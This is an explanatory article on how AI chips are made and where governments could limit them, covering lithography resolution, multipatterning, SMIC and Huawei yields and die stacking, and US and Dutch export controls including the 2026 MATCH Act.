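# Limiting AI through chip hardware: lithography, chip design, and photonic and quantum computing

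## How AI chips are made and where they could be limited

Limiting AI through chip hardware means controlling the physical chips AI runs on to slow AI development or decide who may take part in it. Governments already do some of this. The United States, for example, restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Some researchers and campaigners want to go much further, up to a worldwide halt in production. Both approaches depend on the fact that developers of advanced AI need one kind of chip in very large numbers, and that only a few companies can make it or supply the machines and parts for it.

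AI accelerators are processors built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the computation in modern AI. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, called the TPU and Trainium respectively.

### Why AI takes so many chips

To train a model, a developer runs a huge amount of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers. The calculating capacity this takes is called compute. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An accelerator that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round figure for a recent chip, would take almost 16,000 years to do that many, and a hundred thousand of them working together would take about two months.

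The number of chips used to train OpenAI's models has grown quickly. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips for GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported 25,000 newer ones for GPT-4 in 2023. It also cites an Epoch AI analysis in which about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. So a developer who cannot get more chips can still increase training compute to some extent by training for longer.

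Answering one question with a trained model takes far less compute than training it did, but a popular service answers millions of people all day. Nvidia (2026) said in its annual report that running models had overtaken training as the dominant workload.

### One accelerator, from design to server

Nvidia's engineers, mostly in the United States, first specify what the chip should do. They then turn that into a physical layout with chip design software (EDA), which comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. This takes a year or longer for a leading accelerator. They design for a particular process node, a generation of chipmaking technology with a label such as "7 nm". The label no longer matches any measured length on the chip.

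Nvidia doesn't own a factory, so it sends its design files to a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. The fab is usually owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which turns the files into photomasks that act like stencils for the patterns of the chip's layers. The wafers are polished discs of very pure silicon, typically 300 mm across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are major suppliers of them.

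Inside the fab a cycle begins that repeats layer after layer:

1. A deposition machine lays a thin film of material on the wafer. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are leading makers of deposition and etching machines.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical in which Japanese firms are strong.
3. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the resist with ultraviolet light. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV, 13.5 nm), and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Coarser layers need only deep ultraviolet (DUV).
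4. Chemicals wash away part of the resist, and an etching machine cuts into the material that this uncovers.

At some stages a machine also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts electricity, which is how the fab forms transistors, the chip's switches. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and going from design to mass production takes hundreds of steps and up to four months in the fab's cleanrooms and elsewhere.

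A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangles of finished circuitry called dies. A wafer can hold anywhere from a few dozen dies to thousands (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). Accelerator dies are very large, so their wafers fall at the low end of that range. Testing shows which dies work, and the share that work is called the yield. If a wafer holds 60 dies, the fab gets 48 good ones at a yield of 80% but only 18 at 30%, with the same machines and silicon. A restriction that forces a fab to use worse tools can therefore cut its output by lowering its yield, even if the fab can still print the design.

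The good dies go on to advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory stacks into one unit. For Nvidia's H100, the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024, TSMC places the processor beside six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble the packaged chips into servers, and a data-centre operator wires the servers together.

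How narrow is this chain? Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured each step with the index that competition authorities use, which squares every supplier's percentage share and adds up the results. A market with one supplier scores 10,000. Use of leading AI models scores about 1,150, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography the full 10,000. The shares behind the hardware steps look like this:

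| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share, from Akimitsu |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% in three firms |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and others | 90% in five firms |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% |
| Leading-edge processor fabrication | TSMC | 92% in Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% for the largest firm |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% |

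The fabrication figure draws on work from 2021 and is probably a little high now that TSMC also produces in Arizona. Estimates of Nvidia's share vary. Akimitsu puts a single firm's share of accelerators at 86%, while Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at about half the units sold and just over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Market-share estimates often leave out chips like Google's TPU, which for years Google only rented out. A rule aimed at Nvidia alone would miss about a third of the computing capacity in use.

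### Stock and flow

Limits on manufacturing affect the supply of new chips, not the chips already installed. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators in total. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during that year, measured in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100. If so, about two thirds of the capacity in place at the end of 2025 was less than a year old.

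If chip production had halted at the start of 2025, the world would have ended the year with a third of the compute it actually had. But the halt would not have removed any existing chips. Accelerators last for several years, and Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Developers drop old chips mainly because better ones arrive. Under a halt, no better chips would arrive, so developers would probably keep using the old ones for frontier models for longer than the 3.9-year median.

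### Where a limit could act

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists interventions in chip manufacturing, from withholding machines and materials to inspecting fabs, shutting them down, or requiring control features in every new chip. These interventions and the prospect of different hardware give governments four places to act.

Chipmaking tools are one point where AI chips could be limited. An advanced fab needs machines for lithography, deposition, etching and inspection, along with spare parts and service engineers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that access to one class of machine is of little use if another essential class is missing. A seller who withholds a single type can therefore block a whole production line, though machines already delivered keep working.

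A government could instead withhold other inputs, such as memory, packaging capacity, wafers, chemicals and metals. Akimitsu points out that cutting off a cheap input can stop production, while raising its price has almost no effect. If an input accounts for 1% of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price adds only about 0.1% to that cost. Governments outside the West can also withhold inputs. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States.

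Limits can also apply to the chip's design. US export rules set thresholds partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. These thresholds give designers a reason to build chips that fall just under them. A government could also restrict the design software, or require an on-chip mechanism (a built-in feature that reports on, limits or licenses the chip's use).

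Finally, governments could limit hardware that might replace today's accelerators, such as photonic chips, which calculate with light, and quantum computers, which use the quantum states of very small systems. If either replaced accelerators and was made in different factories, controls on the current supply chain would be much less effective. A government might want rules for this hardware before it becomes important, or might decide that there is nothing to regulate yet.

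### Denying chips to a rival, or slowing everyone

Some people who favour hardware limits want to stop a rival from getting advanced AI while their own side keeps developing it. Others want AI development to slow down everywhere, usually because they think the technology itself is dangerous.

US controls on chip sales to China are meant to deny it advanced chips. According to the *Business* section of Nvidia's February 2026 securities filing, the US government began restricting sales of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best accelerators, to China and Russia in August 2022. It widened the rules to more chips and more countries in October 2023, and in April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling in China. Other proposals aim to limit AI development everywhere. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, proposes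 stopping production of new AI chips worldwide and monitoring the existing ones.

Existing law is designed to keep AI chips from certain buyers. The closest to a global measure was a January 2025 US rule that would have required licences for Nvidia's data-centre chips worldwide. Even that rule sorted countries into three tiers of buyers and did not limit how many accelerators the world could make. In May 2025 the government announced that it would rescind it.

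Denying chips to one country does little to slow AI development worldwide, at least while buyers elsewhere want every chip they can get. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 68% to $194 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, even though by the end of that year the company considered itself effectively shut out of China's data-centre market. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of chips made, and some supply did go to waste. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders that it could no longer use. Still, the controls seem mainly to have changed where the chips went.

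The two aims can also work against each other. Huawei, cut off from TSMC, now has its accelerators built through a separate manufacturing chain, and they made up roughly 6% of the chips sold in 2025. Enforcing a worldwide cap later would mean inspecting that chain as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that controls on chipmaking machines have the opposite effect, because they keep advanced fabs from spreading to more countries and so leave fewer sites to monitor if governments ever agree on restraint. The net effect depends on whether the controls delay a rival's factories more than they spur the rival to build them.

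### Three tests

Whatever its aim, a government needs to know whether a limit binds, meaning that the people it targets end up with less compute than they would otherwise have had. Chip output can grow only as fast as the scarcest input allows, and in late 2025 that input was perhaps high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If there is enough memory for 100 accelerators and enough lithography capacity for 150, cutting lithography capacity by a fifth still leaves enough for 120, so output stays at 100. Smuggling can also weaken a limit. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, though its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

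A limit that works today may not work for long. The target can stockpile, learn to make the missing machine, or find a process that doesn't need it. Even if nobody cheats, algorithmic progress weakens any fixed limit on compute, because better methods reach the same capability with less of it. How long a limit has to last depends on its purpose. A government that wants two years to negotiate a treaty can accept a control that would be useless as a permanent barrier.

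The H20 charge fell on one company and its shareholders, but broader limits would affect the prices paid by people who never buy an accelerator. Restricting lithography machines in general would tend to make phones and cars more expensive. Restricting only the memory that goes into accelerators might make phones and cars cheaper, because demand from AI pushed up memory prices for everyone else in 2025.

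## How lithography limits what a chip can do

A lithography machine works much like a slide projector, except that its optics shrink the mask's pattern as they focus it onto the resist. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes, until copies cover the whole wafer. Engineers call the modern version a scanner because it sweeps a narrow band of light across the mask instead of lighting it all at once. One exposure covers at most about 850 mm², which limits the size of a single die. A finer pattern fits more transistors on a die of that size.

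### The resolution formula

The densest layers of a chip consist largely of parallel lines. The pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, and the half-pitch is half of that. The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print in one exposure is

half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. Fine patterns spread light out at steep angles, and optics that miss this light can't reproduce the pattern. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process, and ASML gives 0.25 as its physical minimum. Fabs push k1 down by shaping the light source and by distorting the mask's pattern to cancel out the blur. According to ASML's *Pushing k1 further*, the company's DUV machines use 4,000 separately controlled mirrors to shape the light.

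With realistic values of k1, the formula gives:

| Scanner | λ | NA | k1 | Half-pitch | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 nm | 80 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 nm | 26 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.32 | 8 nm | 16 nm |

Immersion scanners have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which allows a numerical aperture above 1. Even at the physical limit of k1, they can only reach a half-pitch of about 36 nm.

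EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than 193 nm deep-ultraviolet light, but it prints features only about three times smaller because its optics have a much smaller numerical aperture. Most materials absorb EUV light, so lenses don't work. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes the mirrors used instead, which sit in a vacuum, have over 100 layers of material each, and are polished smooth to within an atom's thickness. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second.

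### Printing finer lines than the scanner can

A fab without EUV can still make lines closer together than 80 nm by building one layer in several patterning steps. This is called multipatterning, and there are two main ways to do it.

One method is to split the layer's pattern between masks. The fab prints every other feature from one mask and etches those features into a hard film under the resist. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist and prints the missing features in the gaps from another mask. Using four masks is called quadruple patterning. In *EPE contribution analysis method of multiple patterning lithography*, Ai, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated quadruple patterning for a layer of tiny vertical connections in a 7 nm process. The connections sit as little as 42 nm apart, and any two less than 110 nm apart have to go on different masks, so the layer needs four. Each mask takes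 a cycle of about ten steps, from coating the wafer to stripping off the remaining coating.

Alignment is the weak point of printing a layer with more than one mask. When one mask prints the whole layer, a small shift moves every feature together and the gaps between them stay the same. If the fab places a second mask 3 nm off, the 42 nm gaps on either side of a feature become 39 nm and 45 nm. A gap that closes can short-circuit the chip. Ai and colleagues found that misalignment mainly affected the gaps, while the size of the holes depended most on the quality of the resist pattern.

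The other method avoids much of the alignment problem by letting a thin film set the spacing:

1. The scanner prints a row of temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch it can manage.
2. A deposition machine covers them with an even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from all the flat surfaces, leaving a thin wall on each side of every mandrel.
4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Two walls now stand where there was one line, so the pitch has halved. This is double patterning.
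5. For quadruple patterning, the fab uses the new lines as mandrels and repeats the deposition and etching, which halves the pitch again.
6. The film also runs around the ends of each mandrel, so the walls form closed loops. The fab has to cut the loops open, and the cuts need masks of their own, as the lithography engineer Fred Chen explains in *SAQP cost reduction*.

*Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a trial in which engineers halved a 90 nm pitch twice, to 22.5 nm. The spacing between the finished lines was off by 0.5 nm on average. The edges were harder to control, with a roughness of about 2.2 nm on lines 7 nm wide at the top.

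Both methods use up scanner time. A layer that needs four exposures occupies the scanner about four times as long as a layer that needs one, so a fab with a fixed number of scanners finishes fewer wafers. Dust and small errors can also ruin dies during each extra round of coating, etching and cleaning. If one round spoils 1% of dies, ten rounds spoil nearly 10%.

EUV may not be cheaper for every layer. Chen argues in *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes* that, for one way of cutting lines on future chips, five DUV masks would cost less and have higher throughput than three DUV masks plus one EUV mask. Quadruple patterning works best for simple, repeating lines. EUV saves the most work on irregular patterns, which need more cuts.

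### What SMIC has made without EUV

The best evidence of DUV's limits comes from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, which has no EUV machines. SMIC used its 7 nm-class N+2 process to make Huawei's Kirin 9000s phone chip in 2023. A denser version of the process, N+3, appeared in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Kirin 9030 Pro for the research firm SemiAnalysis and measured its layers under an electron microscope. Their measurements closely fit the resolution formula. Several of the middle wiring layers have a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, about the smallest that one immersion exposure can print. Two of the lower wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, appear to be made with double patterning. The lowest wires, at 32.5 nm, and the fins that form the transistors,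 at about 32 nm, need quadruple patterning.

The 32.5 nm pitch is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest processors, but that layer only carries short wires inside the smallest circuit blocks. Transistor density is a better comparison, and Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113 million transistors per mm², slightly above the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) places N+3 well short of the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell.

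So SMIC can print the patterns. Whether it can print them cleanly enough to make large chips is a question of yield.

### Why large dies suffer most

Suppose defects fall on a wafer at random and any one of them ruins the die it lands on. If the wafer has D defects per cm² and a die covers A cm², the average die collects A × D defects. The chance that it collects none is

yield = exp(−A × D)

Phone chips are small and accelerators are large, so the same defects affect them very differently:

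| Die | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1.2 cm² | 89% | 70% |
| Accelerator, 8 cm² | 45% | 9% |

Tripling the defect density cuts the number of good phone dies by about a fifth and the number of good accelerator dies by four fifths. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 accelerator dies, so the fab gets 29 good ones at the lower defect density and 6 at the higher. The formula underestimates yield in some ways, because real defects cluster and designers often include spare cores to replace faulty ones. However, it counts working dies as good even if they run too slowly to sell.

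In March 2026 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, judged that N+3 was good enough for phone chips but would "not be a viable solution for data center AI chips". Its reasoning, in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), was that DUV's limits and the newness of the process would cause low yields on much larger dies. The table supports that reasoning at 0.3 defects per cm², where 70% of phone chips would work but only 9% of full-size accelerators would.

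That conclusion is wrong because a data-centre chip doesn't have to be one large die. Huawei's Ascend 950 accelerator uses two dies of about 400 mm² each, while the previous model used two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the change to improve yield. At 0.3 defects per cm², 30% of the smaller dies would work, compared with 14% of the larger ones. According to Epoch AI, SMIC makes the new dies on its N+3 process. One version of the chip was already in mass production in the quarter when TechInsights published its judgement. By May, TechInsights had acknowledged in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that smaller dies with advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields and be commercially viable.

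DUV alone can produce large dies. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, which has an 826 mm² die, on a 7 nm process that used no EUV, though that process was mature and less dense than N+3.

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, and outside estimates are hard to interpret. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) puts N+3 yields at around 20% but gives no die size. If that figure applied to the Kirin 9030, which covers about 1.4 cm², SMIC would have more than 1 defect per cm² and the Ascend 950's dies would yield about 1%, too low for mass production to make sense. If it applied to dies of about 4 cm², the defect density would be 0.4 per cm² and the Kirin would yield 57%, which is much more consistent with what Huawei is selling. In either case, SMIC probably throws away most of the accelerator dies it makes.

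### What a fab without EUV loses

Less advanced lithography most directly limits transistor density. Nvidia's 2026 accelerator, Rubin, uses a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per mm², twice the density of SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects the gap to stay at roughly two to one through 2030 as TSMC and SMIC move to new processes.

Lower density also means fewer good dies per wafer. A design that fills 4 cm² on TSMC's process needs about 8 cm² on SMIC's N+3. If we assume, for illustration, 0.1 defects per cm² at TSMC and 0.3 at SMIC, TSMC would get about 96 good dies from a wafer and SMIC would get 6. This sixteenfold gap comes from both the larger die and the higher defect density.

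The fab's customers also pay in energy. Most of the power a working chip uses goes into charging and discharging its wires and transistors, and follows the formula

power = α × C × V² × f

where α is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle, C is the capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Newer processes can run at a given speed on a lower voltage, and because the voltage is squared, a small reduction saves a lot. Ahmad and Wagner report that the main core of the Kirin 9030 Pro draws 4.5 W, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 W. Much of that difference comes from Apple's better core design, so it would be wrong to blame all of it on lithography.

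### Smaller dies, joined together

Splitting a chip into two dies yields more working chips per wafer because the dies can be tested before they are joined. At 0.3 defects per cm², a 4 cm² die has a 30% chance of working, so two untested dies have a 9% chance of both working, the same as one 8 cm² die. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 4 cm², of which 43 work. That is enough for 21 two-die chips, compared with 6 working chips if each is a single 8 cm² die.

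Packaging then becomes a larger part of the cost. Each extra die or memory stack can fail during assembly, and one failure can waste all the good parts around it. Signals also travel further between dies than within one. Huawei's Ascend 950 also has less logic silicon than its predecessor, about 800 mm² compared with 1,330 mm². The Ascend 950 can do about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

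Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects only about 20% more density from SMIC over that time, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package. Either would raise packaging costs further.

### Stacking

In May 2026 Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, announced LogicFolding, a way of stacking circuits. Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that she said Huawei would use it to make "1.4 nm" chips by 2031 without EUV. TSMC plans to start mass-producing its own 1.4 nm chips in 2028.

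LogicFolding splits a circuit block across two dies and bonds them face to face, so a signal can drop a few micrometres to the other die instead of crossing the chip. The bond fuses copper pads on the two faces. In the first chip to use LogicFolding, the Kirin 9050 Pro of September 2026, the pads sit 1.5 micrometres apart and form 50 million vertical connections. According to Huawei's own measurements, given in He Tingbo's *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per mm², and the chip's AI processor used 66% less power than its predecessor at equal performance.

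The density figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Counting the area of both layers, 238 million becomes 119 million per mm² of silicon, which is less than the 155 million of the flat chip. Stacking fits more transistors into a phone, but a fab that is short of wafers gets fewer transistors out of each one. Huawei's way of counting also raises the density figures for other companies' stacked chips. Ahmad and Wagner applied it to AMD's stacked MI450X accelerator and got 460 million for 2026, against Huawei's target of 295 million for 2031.

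Most of the power saving comes from lower voltage. Huawei cut the AI processor's supply from 0.85 V to 0.55 V, which by the power formula saves 58% on its own. Shorter wires and other changes cut the remaining power by about a fifth. The processor could run at the lower voltage because Huawei gave it four large cores and ran them slowly, whereas the previous chip had one large core and two small ones. A designer could probably get much of the same benefit from a bigger flat die.

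In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi describes a teardown that found most of the computing circuits on the upper die, which appears to use N+3. The lower die holds cache and input-output circuits and uses the older N+2. Major blocks span both dies, but mainly because a core's cache sits underneath it, so this first version looks closer to the stacked cache that AMD already sells than to logic split between two dies. He Tingbo calls this version deliberately conservative.

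For AI accelerators, stacking has three costs that matter more than they do in a phone:

- **Yield.** Huawei bonds whole wafers, so it can't pick out the good dies first. Two 1.2 cm² dies that each yield 70% give a working stack 49% of the time. For two 4 cm² dies at 30% each, the figure is 9%.
- **Heat.** At full speed, the folded blocks put out more heat per mm² than the flat ones did. A phone rarely runs flat out for long, but a data-centre accelerator often does. Intel's stacked Lakefield processor failed commercially because of heat and cost, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026).
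- **Wasted space.** Power and signals reach the upper die through about 80,000 vertical channels in the lower one, which take up about 8% of its usable area.

The technique is still useful, and the American chip designer Qualcomm will reportedly license it (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). But companies with access to EUV can stack dies too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to start selling accelerators with stacked logic, made on a much denser process than SMIC's, in 2028. Huawei's first folded Ascend is not due until 2030.

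### More chips and more electricity

A developer can also accept weaker chips and use more of them. On paper, it takes almost seven Huawei Ascend 950s to match one Nvidia B300 at 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes the better version of the Ascend costs about $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, so the same arithmetic costs about 3.4 times as much on Huawei's chips. For work that depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory, as generating text often does, the same work may cost about as much on either chip.

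Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 accelerators across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 in one rack. Huawei's next system is meant to link up to 8,192. The links need optical modules and switches, which use power and floor space and break down more often than the copper wiring in a single rack. At the largest scale, Huawei can't give every chip a full-speed connection to every other chip, so programmers have to keep heavy traffic between neighbours. The operator also has to pay for electricity for as long as the chips run, which a country with cheap power and a strong reason to build its own AI may be willing to do.

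### A wall or a rising price

Without EUV, chipmakers seem much more likely to face rising costs than a fixed limit on density. By the resolution formula, quadruple patterning can reduce an 80 nm pitch to 20 nm, and SMIC's tightest layers are still at about 32 nm. Ahmad and Wagner sketch two further steps. A future N+4 process could reach about 138 million transistors per mm², matching TSMC's 5 nm process, if SMIC moved two more wiring layers to quadruple patterning. An N+5 process could reach about 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Each step would add only about 20% to density and would be harder than the one before, with more masks and less room for error. Ahmad and Wagner don't expect either process to compete with the leading ones on cost.

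Raising the price of a rival's chips can be enough to hold it back, as long as the leaders keep improving. If its chips cost several times as much per operation, the rival gets less compute for the same money. If everyone lost access to EUV, AI developers would pay more for each operation but would still have accelerators to buy. TSMC and Samsung have far more experience than SMIC and could probably make large accelerators at N6-like density with good yields.

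In 2026 a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limited Huawei's output more than lithography did. Epoch AI expects that to change as Chinese memory production grows. It projects that by 2028 Nvidia will get about nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte of memory as Huawei does, up from almost three times in 2026, and that the weakness of Huawei's chips will increasingly hold the company back.

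## Controls on lithography machines and how long they would hold

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it also sells nearly all immersion DUV machines. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that ASML has 98.7% of the immersion market and Nikon of Japan has the rest. A government that wants to keep advanced lithography from a rival therefore has to deal mainly with one company, at least until the rival can build its own machines.

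### One seller and its suppliers

ASML sold 48 EUV machines and 279 DUV machines in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). An EUV machine costs more than €200 million, and an immersion DUV machine costs less than half as much. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers.

A few of those suppliers would be very hard to replace. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, another German company, makes the laser that vaporises the tin droplets. ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company that makes its light sources, in 2013, and owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its EUV optics. ASML's contracts stop core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, so a competitor would have to reproduce the suppliers' work as well as ASML's.

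Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims the right to control goods made abroad with American technology, including ASML's lithography machines. A company that ignores the rule risks fines and could lose access to that technology. In practice, the United States would find it hard to cut ASML off, because TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips.

Fabs still need ASML after they have bought a machine. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes engineers who work at the fabs full time, calibrating machines and swapping parts. When the laser in a DUV machine wears out, for example, the replacement normally comes from Cymer or its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton.

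ASML may also be able to shut down some machines remotely. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The report doesn't show that ASML could do the same to older DUV machines in China. A fab that feared a shutdown command could also disconnect its machines from outside networks. It would still need spare parts and skilled maintenance, so withdrawing service would work more slowly but would be harder to block.

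### From one blocked sale to a countrywide ban

In 2019 the United States pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and export controls have kept EUV machines out since. In June 2026 US officials suspected that one had reached China anyway, which ASML denied. A single machine would be more useful to China for study than for production, because it would be hard to keep running without ASML's engineers. The wiring in SMIC's newest chips closely fits what DUV multipatterning can print.

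Controls on DUV came later and have more gaps. In October 2022 the United States stopped American companies from supplying or servicing equipment at China's most advanced fabs. The Netherlands began to require export licences for ASML's newer immersion machines in September 2023, and a year later it added two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. But the rules depend partly on which fab is buying. Chinese fabs that make less advanced chips can still import the NXT:1980Di, which can produce 7 nm chips with multipatterning. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project.

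This kind of rule is hard to enforce because the same immersion machine can print a car chip or a layer of an AI accelerator, and because a few machines can make many accelerators. A machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time would make about 1.2 million exposures a year. If an accelerator wafer needs 60 immersion exposures, that is enough for about 20,000 wafers. At 21 working two-die chips per wafer, as in the earlier example, one machine could support more than 400,000 accelerators a year.

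A countrywide ban would remove the need to check which fab has which machine. It would have less effect on the machines already in China. If China ran short of machines, it could switch some existing ones from ordinary chips to accelerators, which need only a small part of its total lithography capacity.

### What the 2026 defence bill would change

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is an attempt by the US Congress to close these gaps and make allies adopt the same rules. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. The version put to a House committee that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would have worked like this:

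1. Within 90 days, US agencies would list the "key chokepoint" machines that China and other countries of concern can't match, along with the fabs in those countries that make advanced chips.
2. US diplomats would ask allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to ban sales of those machines to the whole of each country of concern. Allies would also refuse most other equipment to the listed fabs and require licences for servicing what they already had.
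3. After 240 days, with one possible extension of 60, the US Commerce Department would apply American controls to equipment from any ally that hadn't done so. It could claim authority over a foreign machine with any controlled American content at all.
4. The department could lift those controls once an ally matched them, but would have to bring them back if the ally later weakened its own.

The committee version would have expired five years after becoming law. ChinaTalk describes the act as a way to make the controls nearly permanent, because a future president couldn't drop them without Congress. But with a five-year limit, a law passed in December 2026 would expire in December 2031, probably before China had good immersion machines of its own. Congress would have to renew it just as it began to matter most for China's long-term plans.

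On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the annual US defence bill for 2027 that includes the MATCH Act. That morning, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had reported a warning from Senator Ruben Gallego that the act might have to wait until 2027.

The South Korean newspaper 부산일보 reports in *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) that the bill's controls would include immersion DUV machines. They would also include advanced machines for hybrid bonding, which Huawei uses to join stacked dies, and for thermocompression bonding, which memory makers use to stack HBM. The Commerce Department would have 150 days after the bill became law to issue the rules. If allies didn't adopt similar controls, the United States would extend its own to their equipment.

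The bill exempts existing fabs in China if their owners' headquarters and ultimate parent company are outside the countries of concern, so Samsung and SK Hynix could keep equipping their existing Chinese plants. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on the issue under President Biden, said the equipment rules were weaker than in the original bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes earlier cuts to objections from allies and US technology companies, but the countrywide limit on immersion DUV remained after those cuts.

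As of 9 December the bill was not yet law. The House could vote on it that week, and it would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. It would also limit sales of AI chips to China and require security features in exported ones.

It is less clear what the negotiated text does about servicing. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 9 December said the act would ban servicing, but that description came from a statement the act's sponsors made in April, and the bill had changed since then.

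### The dispute over servicing

Supporters of a service ban point out that American toolmakers already can't service machines at China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can. They consider this unfair to American companies, which lose the income while foreign competitors keep theirs. They also expect a service ban to limit production more than a sales ban, because a fab can keep making chips at its present rate without new machines but may have to make fewer without maintenance. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think the machines would all stop working within a year.

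That seems too pessimistic about China's ability to cope. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire their field engineers in China, and some of those engineers work for subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, Chinese fabs could offer those engineers higher pay to keep doing the work. ChinaTalk expects parts to be the bigger problem, but Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply light sources, and unauthorised dealers sell copies of other parts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes Chinese fabs already using outside engineers and grey-market parts on older ASML machines.

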